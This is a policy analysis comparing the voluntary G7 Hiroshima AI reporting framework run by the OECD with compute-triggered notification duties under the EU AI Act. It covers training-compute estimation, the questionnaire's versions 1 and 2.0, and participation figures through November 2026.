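# Voluntary reporting under the G7 Hiroshima framework compared with compute-triggered notification to governments

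## Reporting by choice and reporting by compute threshold

A few companies build the most advanced AI models, and outsiders see little of the work. A government can test a product once it is on sale, but it cannot tell from outside which models are in training, how large they are, or whether the developer looked for dangerous abilities before release. Specialists also struggle to get this kind of information. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) noted that developers seldom publish how much computing they used for training. Several companies had just released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but only the Chinese company DeepSeek had described its training in detail. Erben and colleagues had to base much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations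 with company employees.

Governments have set up two kinds of arrangement to narrow this gap. Under voluntary public reporting, an organisation chooses whether to publish an account of how it manages risk. The main example is the Hiroshima framework, which consists of a questionnaire and a public register. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has run it since February 2025 at the G7's request. Under compute-triggered notification, a developer must tell a government about a model once the amount of computation used to train it passes a threshold set in law. The European Union has required this since August 2025, and the United States did so between 2023 and 2025 under an executive order.

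### Four features of a reporting arrangement

Any reporting arrangement has a trigger, a recipient, a required content, and some consequence (possibly none) if nobody reports.

Organisations choose whether to report under the Hiroshima framework. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is open to developers, deployers and providers of advanced AI regardless of model size, so a company that only uses other firms' models can take part. The EU duty begins at 10^25 FLOP of training compute (explained below). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider (a company that puts a model on the European market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The American order set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and also covered planned training.

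The two kinds of report also go to different recipients. The OECD publishes every Hiroshima report in full, so competitors, journalists and customers can read it at the same time as governments. An EU notification goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Providers submit it through EU SEND, the confidential channel named in the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

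A Hiroshima report covers much more than an EU notification. Its questions follow the 11 actions in the G7's Code of Conduct, a 2023 list of voluntary steps for developers of advanced AI, and cover topics such as risk assessment and incident reporting. An EU notification can be very short. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) asks in particular for the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the provider estimated it. The provider may add arguments that its model does not pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Besides notifying the Commission, a provider above the threshold must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

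An organisation that never files a Hiroshima report faces no consequences. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one that has joined can lose its place on the register if it goes more than a year without reporting, ignores a request for more material, or is found to have given false information or acted against its own report. The OECD's staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered all the questions and has provided working links, but not whether its answers are true, so somebody else would have to discover a false one. A provider that fails to notify the EU risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can also classify the model on its own initiative. Its power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block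 market access*), a year after the duty to notify.

These features can also be combined in other ways. A law could require large developers to publish their reports, and a voluntary scheme could pass its reports to a regulator in confidence. Contrasting "voluntary" with "mandatory" therefore mixes several differences together. A company's Hiroshima report may be vague because nobody compelled the company to write it or because its competitors were going to read it, and these two causes call for different remedies.

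### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation on decimal numbers. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 processor running at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 4,000 of these chips three months at top speed, and longer in practice because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data.

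A developer can work out the figure from the design of the model. The model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from text cut into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. For every token the computer makes a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and then a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters so that the prediction improves. The forward pass costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass costs about twice as much. Together that makes six operations for each parameter and each token:

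C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The formula suits large dense models, which use every parameter to process every token.

A dense model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has an estimated training compute of 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the estimate rises to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have to notify the Commission. The American order would not have required the developer to notify anyone, since this is about a third of its 10^26 threshold.

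The larger example is close to a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Erben and colleagues used to check the rule-of-thumb formula. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation that includes the extra computation for long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. A 400-billion-parameter model that uses 40 billion of them per token would come to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP on the same data, well below both thresholds.

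Another way to calculate training compute is to multiply the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of a chip and the share of that speed the run achieved. Language-model training usually achieves 20% to 60% of peak speed. At 40%, training the 400-billion-parameter example would take about nine weeks on the 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1. This method is easier for an outsider to check because it requires no knowledge of the model's design. Erben and colleagues recommend it to regulators mainly for that reason and for its simplicity.

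An error of a few per cent makes no difference for most models, but it might for the 100-billion-parameter example. The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes accurate to within 30%, so a reported 9 × 10^24 could correspond to a true figure of almost 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The total also depends on which stages of training are counted. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training, the long main run on the bulk of the data, because later fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% and developers repeat it many times. The EU counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning. Leaving aside a small robotics model, the largest addition Heim and Koessler knew of was about 14%, and the 100-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold with about 11% more compute.

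### Why regulators count compute

A regulator that wants to hear about a model before its release needs a trigger that is measurable by then, and few quantities qualify. The number of users is known only after release, and capability tests can't be run before training. Developers can estimate compute before training because a large run needs thousands of chips and a budget, both of which they have to reserve in advance. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate their compute before the main run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold.

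The Commission also chose compute, at a lower threshold of 10^23, to decide which models count as "general-purpose". It considered a precise list of the defining abilities unfeasible, and chose compute because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number that companies can estimate fairly easily. Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. A developer may be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making it less capable, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. In principle, the companies that rent out chips could also confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data.

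Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about 7 million dollars and a 10^26 run about 70 million. They counted only chip rental for the final run, at a price they called optimistic. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gave tens of millions of euros for a run at 10^25. On either estimate, a threshold at this level spares university groups and most small firms, which is much of its political appeal. That protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the amount of computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that pace, the same run costs a tenth as much after seven years.

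Compute's connection with risk is the weakest reason for using a compute threshold. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, the measure of its prediction errors, and a lower loss tends to come with greater capabilities. Greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk, since people can misuse the model for more things and will rely on it more heavily. These relationships are all loose, which is why Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk."

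They proposed using compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then testing those models' actual capabilities to determine which safeguards they need. They argued that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and final the duties attached to it should be. Notification fits this principle well because a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold loses some time on a form, whereas a costly safeguard required because of a FLOP count alone could be a large and pointless expense. EU law already had a filter of this type for online platforms, which must assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union.

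The argument is a better justification for tolerating false alarms than for tolerating missed models, because a dangerous model below the threshold triggers no notification and so never gets the closer look. How often that happens depends on how well compute still tracks capability. Hooker (2024) warned that compute thresholds could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler, writing partly in reply, expected any decoupling to be gradual. A year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, reported that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had already weakened, as developers found gains from longer reasoning at the time of use and from training data written by other models. They still supported the threshold as a way to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because they judged every alternative worse as an early signal. The EU has a partial remedy for missed models, since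 the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones, though it must first learn of the model by some other route.

### Coverage, uptake and informativeness

The two kinds of arrangement can be compared on coverage, uptake and informativeness. Coverage is the set of organisations and models that an arrangement's rules apply to. Uptake is the share of organisations that report, out of all those that may or must do so. Informativeness is the amount of new, reliable information that a report gives its reader.

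Almost any organisation that develops or uses advanced AI in an eligible country may report under the Hiroshima framework, yet the first round brought in only 25 reports. A compute threshold can have full compliance but cover very little. When *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) appeared, no known model had passed 10^26 FLOP, so a duty that applied only to finished models above that level would have had no known violators and no reports.

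Informativeness is the hardest of the three to judge because it depends on the reader. If every provider notified the EU on time, the AI Office would have a list of the largest models on the European market or on their way to it, which it could not get from public sources. The public would learn nothing from the notifications themselves. A Hiroshima report gives any reader pages describing a company's safety practices, but much of it may repeat what the company had already published. The OECD does not verify the report, and no one else outside the company is required to.

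## The Hiroshima framework's first version and its 25 reports

The Hiroshima framework goes back to May 2023, when G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and told their ministers to hold talks on generative AI before the end of the year. These talks became the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). In December 2023 the ministers adopted its results, mainly a set of principles for everyone who works with AI and a more detailed Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems.

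### The 11 actions of the Code of Conduct

In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the governments called on developers to take these voluntary actions:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities and patterns of misuse after release.
3. Publish what each system can and cannot do, and which uses suit it.
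4. Share information and report incidents among developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders.
7. Give users ways to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks, where technically feasible.
8. Put research on risks, and investment in remedies, first.
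9. Favour systems that address problems such as climate change, global health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate.
11. Manage the quality of input data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Some of these actions are specific enough that an outsider could in principle tell if a company neglected them. Under action 1, developers should test a system at several points, especially before release, in secure environments and partly with independent testers. The G7 listed hazards to look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. Action 9 is much vaguer, so it would be hard to prove that a company had broken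 it.

The G7 addressed the Code to developers of "the most advanced AI systems" without defining the phrase or setting a model size at which the actions begin to apply. It asked developers to act in proportion to the risks, and let each country put the actions into practice in its own way. The G7 intended the Code as a stopgap, not a substitute for legislation, and asked organisations to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Whether reports on the Code could still serve some of the purposes of a legal duty depends on what companies put in them.

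### From the Code to the first reports

A list of voluntary actions is of little use to outsiders if they cannot see whether anyone follows it, and in the Code the G7 promised to develop monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD. Ministers returned to this promise when they met in Verona and Trento in March 2024. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), known as the Trento Declaration, they wrote that monitoring was meant to make developers more accountable and to find out what effect the Code was having. It would cover only organisations that had chosen to commit to the Code.

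The OECD then drafted a questionnaire with help from companies, academics and civil society groups. It tested the draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024 on 20 organisations from 10 countries, including large technology companies, start-ups, research institutes and firms that audit AI systems. According to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the remaining work was to shorten the text where possible, build an online form, propose a brand to identify participants, and compare the draft with other reporting schemes so that companies would not have to do the same work twice. The G7 members agreed on the questions and the basic operating rules at the end of 2024, and the framework opened on 7 February 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide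 for organisations considering joining.

At the launch, the OECD named six American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven Japanese companies that had already pledged to report. The deadline for the first round was 15 April, and the OECD accepted reports at any time after that. All 13 companies reported. Twelve were among the 19 organisations in the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, which accompanied the first published reports that spring, and Amazon reported later in the year.

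After that the total grew slowly, to 20 by June 2025, 24 by late November and 25 by May 2026. In almost 15 months, the framework attracted only 12 organisations that had not pledged before it opened. Of the 25 listed by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, nine are Japanese and seven are American. The other nine, one of which is a preparatory school, come from Canada, Denmark, Germany, India, Israel, Romania and South Korea.

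### The 39 questions

The first version of the form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD linked each section to particular actions in the Code.

| Section | Questions | Actions in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
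| Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

The actual number of questions is higher because several items combine more than one. One item in the first section covers the use of risk metrics, channels for reporting flaws, and rewards for responsible disclosure. The security item has five parts.

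Some questions call for a description, such as "When does testing take place in secure environments, if at all, and how?" Others can be answered in one word, such as "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?" Fourteen of the 39 items begin with "Does your organization", but only one, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, has a yes-or-no field. Organisations could answer all the other items at any length.

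The OECD's questions do not cover training compute, the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the chips used or any training run in progress. The closest questions are about how the organisation protects unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy to run the model) and whether it provides information about the sources of its training data. An organisation can complete the form without naming any model. Even if every developer filed a report, a government could not use the answers to list the largest models, or learn that a larger one was coming, unless the developers volunteered the information.

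Under action 3 of the Code, developers should publish evaluation details and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. On the form, the OECD asks only whether the organisation publishes such material, how often it updates it and which kinds of results it includes. A company that already publishes detailed reports on its models can truthfully answer with a yes and a link, and a reader who knows those reports learns nothing new.

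### Joining, checking and delisting

An organisation may take part if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative) or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, is a joint project of the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two research organisations in Washington. It points out that the rule excludes organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process through its Friends Group, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Three of the 13 are EU members (Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus), though, and their organisations might qualify because the EU itself adheres to the Recommendation.

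For the reporting framework, the OECD defines advanced AI as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This describes practically all AI, so the definition excludes hardly anyone. The Code was for developers of the most advanced systems, but the framework is open to a school and to consultancies with fewer than ten employees.

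Whoever submits a report must tick a box to confirm that, to the best of their knowledge, the information is accurate and truthful at the time of submission. On its register, the OECD makes organisations responsible for the accuracy of their reports and tells them to leave out confidential or proprietary data. A public register probably needs this rule, but it keeps the details that developers guard most closely out of the reports. The OECD also warns that participation does not amount to compliance with any other framework, so a company with a legal duty to notify a government must still do so.

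The OECD may request supporting information that it will not publish, but its secretariat checks only eligibility, completeness and links. Such a request would therefore not amount to verification, and a place on the register does not mean that the OECD endorses an organisation's practices or certifies that it follows the Code.

At the launch the OECD said yearly updates were welcome, but its rules require participants to complete the form at least every 12 months. The first 19 participants had all reported by about April 2025, and all were still on the Japanese ministry's list on 1 May 2026. If any had not renewed by then, the OECD had let them stay, which its rules allow because an organisation that misses the deadline "may" lose its place.

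An organisation can also be delisted if it turns out to be based in an ineligible jurisdiction. The most demanding ground for delisting is contradicting one's own report. A company that reported thorough testing before every release and then released an untested model would risk delisting if somebody found out. This rule may encourage companies to write vague reports, since those are harder to contradict.

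### The OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the 20 reports it had received by then. The companies described a wide variety of ways to evaluate risk. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis, organisations combined measurements with expert judgement, and many used red-teaming or had AI tools help test other AI systems. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model must have additional safeguards. Larger technology companies paid more attention to risks to society and had more advanced methods for evaluating them, while smaller organisations concentrated on the risks in their own sectors.

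Openness about training data was uneven. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier look at the first 19 reports, found that practices "remain inconsistent". Developers had documented some open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) thoroughly, but other developers disclosed less, especially companies that sell to other businesses. These companies often inform their clients privately, which may be enough for the clients but doesn't inform researchers or the public. Some organisations let website owners opt out of having their content collected.

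On content authentication, most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, through policies, disclaimers or product design. Far fewer had technical tools for marking AI output, such as watermarks, cryptographic signatures and content credentials (data attached to a file that record where it came from). A few large companies led in adopting these tools, and the OECD described some of their projects as pilots. This is the most useful of the three findings for policymakers because it shows which practice is already common and which is still rare.

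These findings rest on what the organisations wrote about themselves. When the OECD reports that developers have capability thresholds, it means that the developers said they had them. Nobody checked whether a model had ever reached a threshold or what the company did next. The summary also makes claims about change over time, such as that investment in AI safety is growing. These claims depend on the companies' own accounts, because there was no earlier round of reports to compare. The OECD designed and runs the framework, so it also has an interest in its success.

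Participants wanted clearer guidance, simpler forms and separate modules for different kinds of organisation. They strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty and discourage others from joining. If companies can choose whether to report and what to include, a ranking would reward those that don't disclose their weaknesses. But without some means of comparison, a company with strong safeguards gains little over one that merely describes its safeguards well.

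### The Brookings study of 24 reports

The OECD's analysis and a set of interviews by University of Tokyo researchers covered only organisations that had taken part. Bogen and colleagues drew on a wider range of sources. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed people who had helped design the framework, members of civil society groups, and practitioners at major companies that develop or use AI.

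The survey is the weakest of these sources. Respondents came from LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. The answers therefore cannot show what the AI industry as a whole thinks. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The share who know it at all is probably lower in the wider field, since people who answer a survey about AI governance tend to follow the subject.

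The study discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose reports it examined, are unrestricted donors to Brookings. One of its ten authors, Joshua Meltzer, contributed while at Brookings but had become a principal for global AI policy at Amazon Web Services by publication. Anyone can check the study's counts against the public reports, so these ties matter mainly for its judgements, such as the view that the framework is a significant advance. Some of its sharpest criticism is of large model developers, which would be surprising if the donors had shaped it.

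The first problem for a reader is that the reports have little in common. They range from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60, with OpenAI's at 30 and Anthropic's at 10. By Bogen and colleagues' page counts, the 24 reports total 500 pages, and half have 17 pages or fewer. Length is a poor guide to content. The second-longest report, at 43 pages, is from TELUS Digital, which marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

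The reports also differ in what they cover. In 13 of them the organisation described practices across the whole company, and in 10 it mixed company-wide policies with information on particular models. Only one organisation took a mainly model-specific approach. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), and the rest combined the two roles or took some other approach. Participants had told the OECD that they were unsure which of these it wanted. The differences can make it hard to compare how two companies test their models, because one may describe its latest model while the other describes company-wide governance.

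Bogen and colleagues see a benefit in the same flexibility. A uniform form would contain many questions that are irrelevant to a small consultancy or that it could not answer, and might lead it to give misleading answers. Because the questions were open, three businesses with fewer than ten employees could take part alongside Microsoft and Google, and a telecommunications company could explain how it fitted AI into its existing risk management. This flexibility is useful if the aim is to spread sound habits through a varied industry. It is of little help to readers who want to know about the few developers of the most powerful models, and those developers could easily have answered stricter questions. Bogen and colleagues therefore recommended different guidance for different types of organisation and a mix of structured and open questions. Version 2.0, which the OECD introduced in May 2026,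 combines multiple-choice and written answers.

A second problem is that the individual reports lack detail. Organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures, such as error rates or benchmark scores, that would help readers judge how well these worked. They tended to say they had privacy policies without explaining, for example, how they obscured personal details in training data. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out, so a review board mentioned in a report might exist only as a proposal.

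Bogen and colleagues put part of the blame on the questions, many of which showed whether an organisation did something but not how. The companies' choices also contributed. Some developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) wrote at length about their governance but relied on documents they had published elsewhere and stayed vague about how their policies worked in practice. Others gave short answers with links. The researchers noted that companies under intense public scrutiny may, paradoxically, give less detail despite having ample capacity to provide it.

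About a third of the 24 reports used links extensively. A company can change a linked page after filing its report, so a reader a year later may not be able to tell what the company originally claimed. The secretariat checks that the links work, but this doesn't prevent such changes. Bogen and colleagues want companies to answer in the form itself, even if they have to copy the text from elsewhere. They also want reports to state which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, when, and with what result.

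These gaps also make it harder to learn what effect the Code was having, which was the second purpose the ministers set out in Trento. A reader would need to know what companies did before and after they adopted the Code, and the first reports seldom make clear even what companies do now.

Supporters of the framework can point to benefits inside the companies. Several participants told the OECD that writing the report had clarified who was responsible for what and had improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. Bogen and colleagues also found the process useful for identifying gaps and bringing together scattered policies. These benefits are plausible, and they would matter even if nobody outside the company read the report. However, the evidence is thin. The survey included a question on whether completing the form had helped change the organisation's policies,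 but the published findings give no tally of the answers. A company could also get the same benefits from an internal review, without publishing anything.

Despite these benefits, fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had served on the framework's design task force filed a report. That figure would matter less if some of the 17 were universities or civil society groups with no AI practices of their own to describe, which is possible because the OECD had consulted such bodies as well as companies. Participation was higher in the HAIP Partners Community, a group of 27 companies and international organisations that support the process. Most of its developers and deployers filed reports. To encourage others to join, Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large buyers of AI could count a substantial report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding.

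## Version 2.0 and the reports of 2026

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris, alongside a G7 ministers' meeting, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) promised a simpler form, questions suited to each organisation's role, and coverage of newer technology such as AI agents. In its press release, the OECD (2026) said it wanted to reach beyond large model developers to the many other organisations that develop and use AI, with particular help for small and medium-sized firms. Including these organisations is a sensible way to spread good practice, but it does little to help governments learn more about the largest models.

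### The new form

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions in the same seven sections as before. An organisation first ticks one or more roles: model developer, application developer (which builds products on top of models) or deployer. Symbols beside each question show which roles the OECD recommends it for.

According to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, a French press report on the launch, model developers, application developers and deployers no longer answer exactly the same questions. The difference is small. The OECD recommends 21 of the 31 questions to all three groups and another eight to both kinds of developer. One question, on the sources of training data, is for model developers alone, and one, on telling users that they are dealing with AI, is for application developers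 and deployers. A deployer therefore has 22 questions to consider, while a company that trains the largest models has 30, the same number as a firm that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model.

Most questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers. For example, an organisation ticks the methods it uses to find vulnerabilities and misuse, such as internal red-teaming, independent red-teaming, benchmarks or incident reports. It then describes how it decides to deploy a system, including who has the authority, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place.

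AI agents are systems that can plan and act with some autonomy, often by using other software. The new questions on agents follow the same pattern. An organisation states whether it develops or deploys agents and ticks the controls it applies: limits on what the agent may do, human approval or interruption, monitoring, and logs of its actions. Elsewhere, the OECD asks how the organisation assesses risks from several agents interacting, and whether it can interrupt a sequence of actions or withdraw an agent's authority after deployment.

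Small firms get the same form as everyone else, with an optional box for their size. The form has eight fewer numbered questions than the first version, but more than 40 lettered follow-ups. The OECD estimated that the pilot version would take three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation could gather the information. The ready-made answers probably help small firms more than the lower number of questions. A firm that rents its AI from a larger company can tick that it has delegated security to its provider by contract, and can leave irrelevant stages of a system's life blank. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* points out that companies that must document their compliance with EU rules can also reuse much of that material.

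As in the first version, the OECD asks nothing about training compute, the size of models or training runs in progress.

### What became of the first-round complaints

First-round participants did not know whether to write as developers or as deployers. The role boxes solve this problem for an organisation with a single role. A large technology company that trains models, builds products on them and uses them in its own business can tick all three boxes, but it still gives one answer to each question, so readers may not know which activity an answer describes.

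Participants had also asked whether they should describe particular models or the whole company. Nearly all the questions in version 2.0 are about "your organization", and it has no field for a model's name, so the OECD has in effect chosen the company. This should make the reports more alike, but they remain very different from a compute-triggered notification, which concerns one identifiable model.

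The tick-boxes best address the complaint that reports were hard to compare. A reader can now count how many organisations claim to use independent red-teaming, which the first version's open questions made difficult. But a company that gives outside testers an afternoon ticks the same box as one that gives them several months. Only the written answers can show that difference, and the OECD sets no minimum level of detail for them. Anyone can also publish a ranking of companies by number of ticks, although first-round participants strongly opposed rankings. A company that expects to be ranked this way has a reason to tick boxes in doubtful cases.

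University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed 11 of the first participants found that companies used words such as "safety" and "robustness" in different senses, and proposed a shared glossary. In version 2.0 the OECD defines several terms, including red-teaming and AI agents, but it lists "safety" and "robustness or reliability" as tick-boxes in a question about research without defining either. The researchers also wanted each organisation to state whether it was writing for policymakers, customers or the public, but the form has no place for this.

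Bogen and colleagues had found that figures such as error rates were missing from the first reports. Most questions now have a field, connected to an OECD catalogue, where an organisation names the tools and metrics it uses, but it does not have to give the results. The problem they raised about links that companies can later change may even have grown, because the OECD now requests web addresses in several places.

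Verification has hardly changed, since the OECD still does not check whether reports are true. Bogen and colleagues had recommended a dedicated field for stating which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, but there is still none. A new question on whether a national AI safety or security institute took part in the organisation's testing could help a little, since falsely answering "yes" would be risky when the institutes would know.

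### Naming risks and the measures against them

Another criticism concerns the link between an organisation's risks and its safeguards. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for statements about 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely connected a measure to a specific risk. Without that connection, outsiders cannot judge whether the measure is adequate or whether the company has overlooked a serious risk.

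Saeri and colleagues found the same gap in the Hiroshima framework. They credited version 2.0 with asking more structured questions and paying attention to agents and severe risks. But the OECD does not ask which AI risks an organisation faces, or which measure addresses which risk. They argued that a company could describe its whole risk management process without naming any of those risks.

The questionnaire largely supports this criticism. In question 1, the OECD asks how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks. A company can tick boxes to say that it keeps an internal list of risks, follows an external standard and consults outsiders, without revealing what is on the list. In a compulsory follow-up, the OECD asks about the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable, and adds that organisations "may also describe" situations in which their systems could pose such a risk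 and how their safeguards increase with a model's capabilities. A full answer would give Saeri and colleagues much of what they want, but companies can leave these descriptions out. A company without formal thresholds may describe its decision-making process instead.

The criticism is slightly too strong, because the OECD itself names some risks and asks for the measures against them: leaks of confidential data, outputs that infringe copyright, and insiders who misuse their access. A company that answers these questions does connect its measures to risks, but many businesses already manage these risks for legal or commercial reasons. The form has no comparable question about models that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Those dangers appear only as examples in a tick-box about capability thresholds.

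This omission matters because companies that choose which risks to discuss tend to favour more ordinary ones. Among the general-purpose AI developers in the study, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. These percentages come from 15 companies at most. The sample contained only companies listed on a stock exchange, so it did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Saeri and colleagues also excluded documents about individual models, in which a developer might well discuss misalignment, so the true contrast may be smaller. They collected most of their documents in early 2026, before version 2.0 existed, so the study is evidence about the new form and about companies' habits, but not about the new reports.

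Saeri and colleagues respond to a possible objection from companies, that a list of risks would advertise their weaknesses. They argue that a company can acknowledge a risk without explaining its defences in detail, much as American public companies must describe how they manage cybersecurity risk. They propose a common core of risks for all large companies, with additional ones for particular sectors and roles. The OECD could accommodate this without redesigning its form, which already has tables for an organisation's contacts with outsiders and for the stages of a system's life. It could add a table that pairs each risk with the measures against it.

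### The first 31 reports

Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, and the OECD has published two early analyses of them. *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November, emphasised that readers could now see both how many organisations claimed a practice and how they carried it out. *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, gave the first detailed figures on a single subject.

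Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Some have only a handful for internal research, while others include agents in thousands of product releases. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they handle agents when managing risk over a system's life.

Only eight of the 26 describe assessing the whole system as well as the model. They consider the tools and data an agent can reach, its memory, the other systems it connects to and the work it supports. These can matter as much as the model does. A model that can only draft an email is less dangerous than the same model with permission to send it. A small staff can do this kind of assessment. One of the eight, a business with fewer than ten employees, checks which tools and connections each AI product can reach and what the product could do without a person involved.

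The figure of 20 is a more reliable measure of what organisations do than the figure of eight. The form has a tick-box for practices that identify agent risks, but none for assessing the whole system. The figure of eight therefore presumably comes from the written answers and leaves out any organisation that makes such assessments without mentioning them.

The answers from the remaining six organisations may be the most informative. These organisations have agents and could have ticked a box for identifying agent risks, yet they reported no specific practice. Companies have a motive to exaggerate their precautions and little motive to understate them, so an unflattering answer is easier to believe than a flattering one, even though nobody has checked either. If several organisations keep giving such answers, readers will be able to learn from the tick-boxes about missing precautions that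 tended to be hard to see in answers to the first version's open questions.

### Reports, renewals and pledges

On 30 November 2026 the OECD's register contained 35 reports under version 2.0, alongside the 25 from 2025. The new version had attracted more reports in six months than the first had in total. Of the 35, 16 came from organisations that had reported before and 19 from first-time reporters, which brought the total number of reporting organisations to 44.

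Ten of the 19 newcomers are French, whereas no French organisation reported in the first round. Nine of the first 25 organisations to report were from Japan, which began the Hiroshima process, and France held the G7 presidency when the OECD launched version 2.0. This suggests that a host country's efforts to recruit participants may matter as much as a simpler form. The register does not list organisations' sizes, so readers cannot quickly tell how many of the newcomers are small firms.

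Almost any user or developer of AI in an eligible country may report, so nobody can calculate uptake as a share of all eligible organisations. It can be measured against two smaller groups, the first-round reporters and the organisations that pledged in May. The figures below come from comparing the register with the pledge list that the OECD published at the launch.

| Group | Organisations | Reported under version 2.0 by 30 November 2026 |
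|---|---|---|
| First-round reporters | 25 | 16 (64%) |
| All named organisations that pledged in May | 55 | 20 (36%) |
| Pledged, and had reported in the first round | 15 | 10 (67%) |
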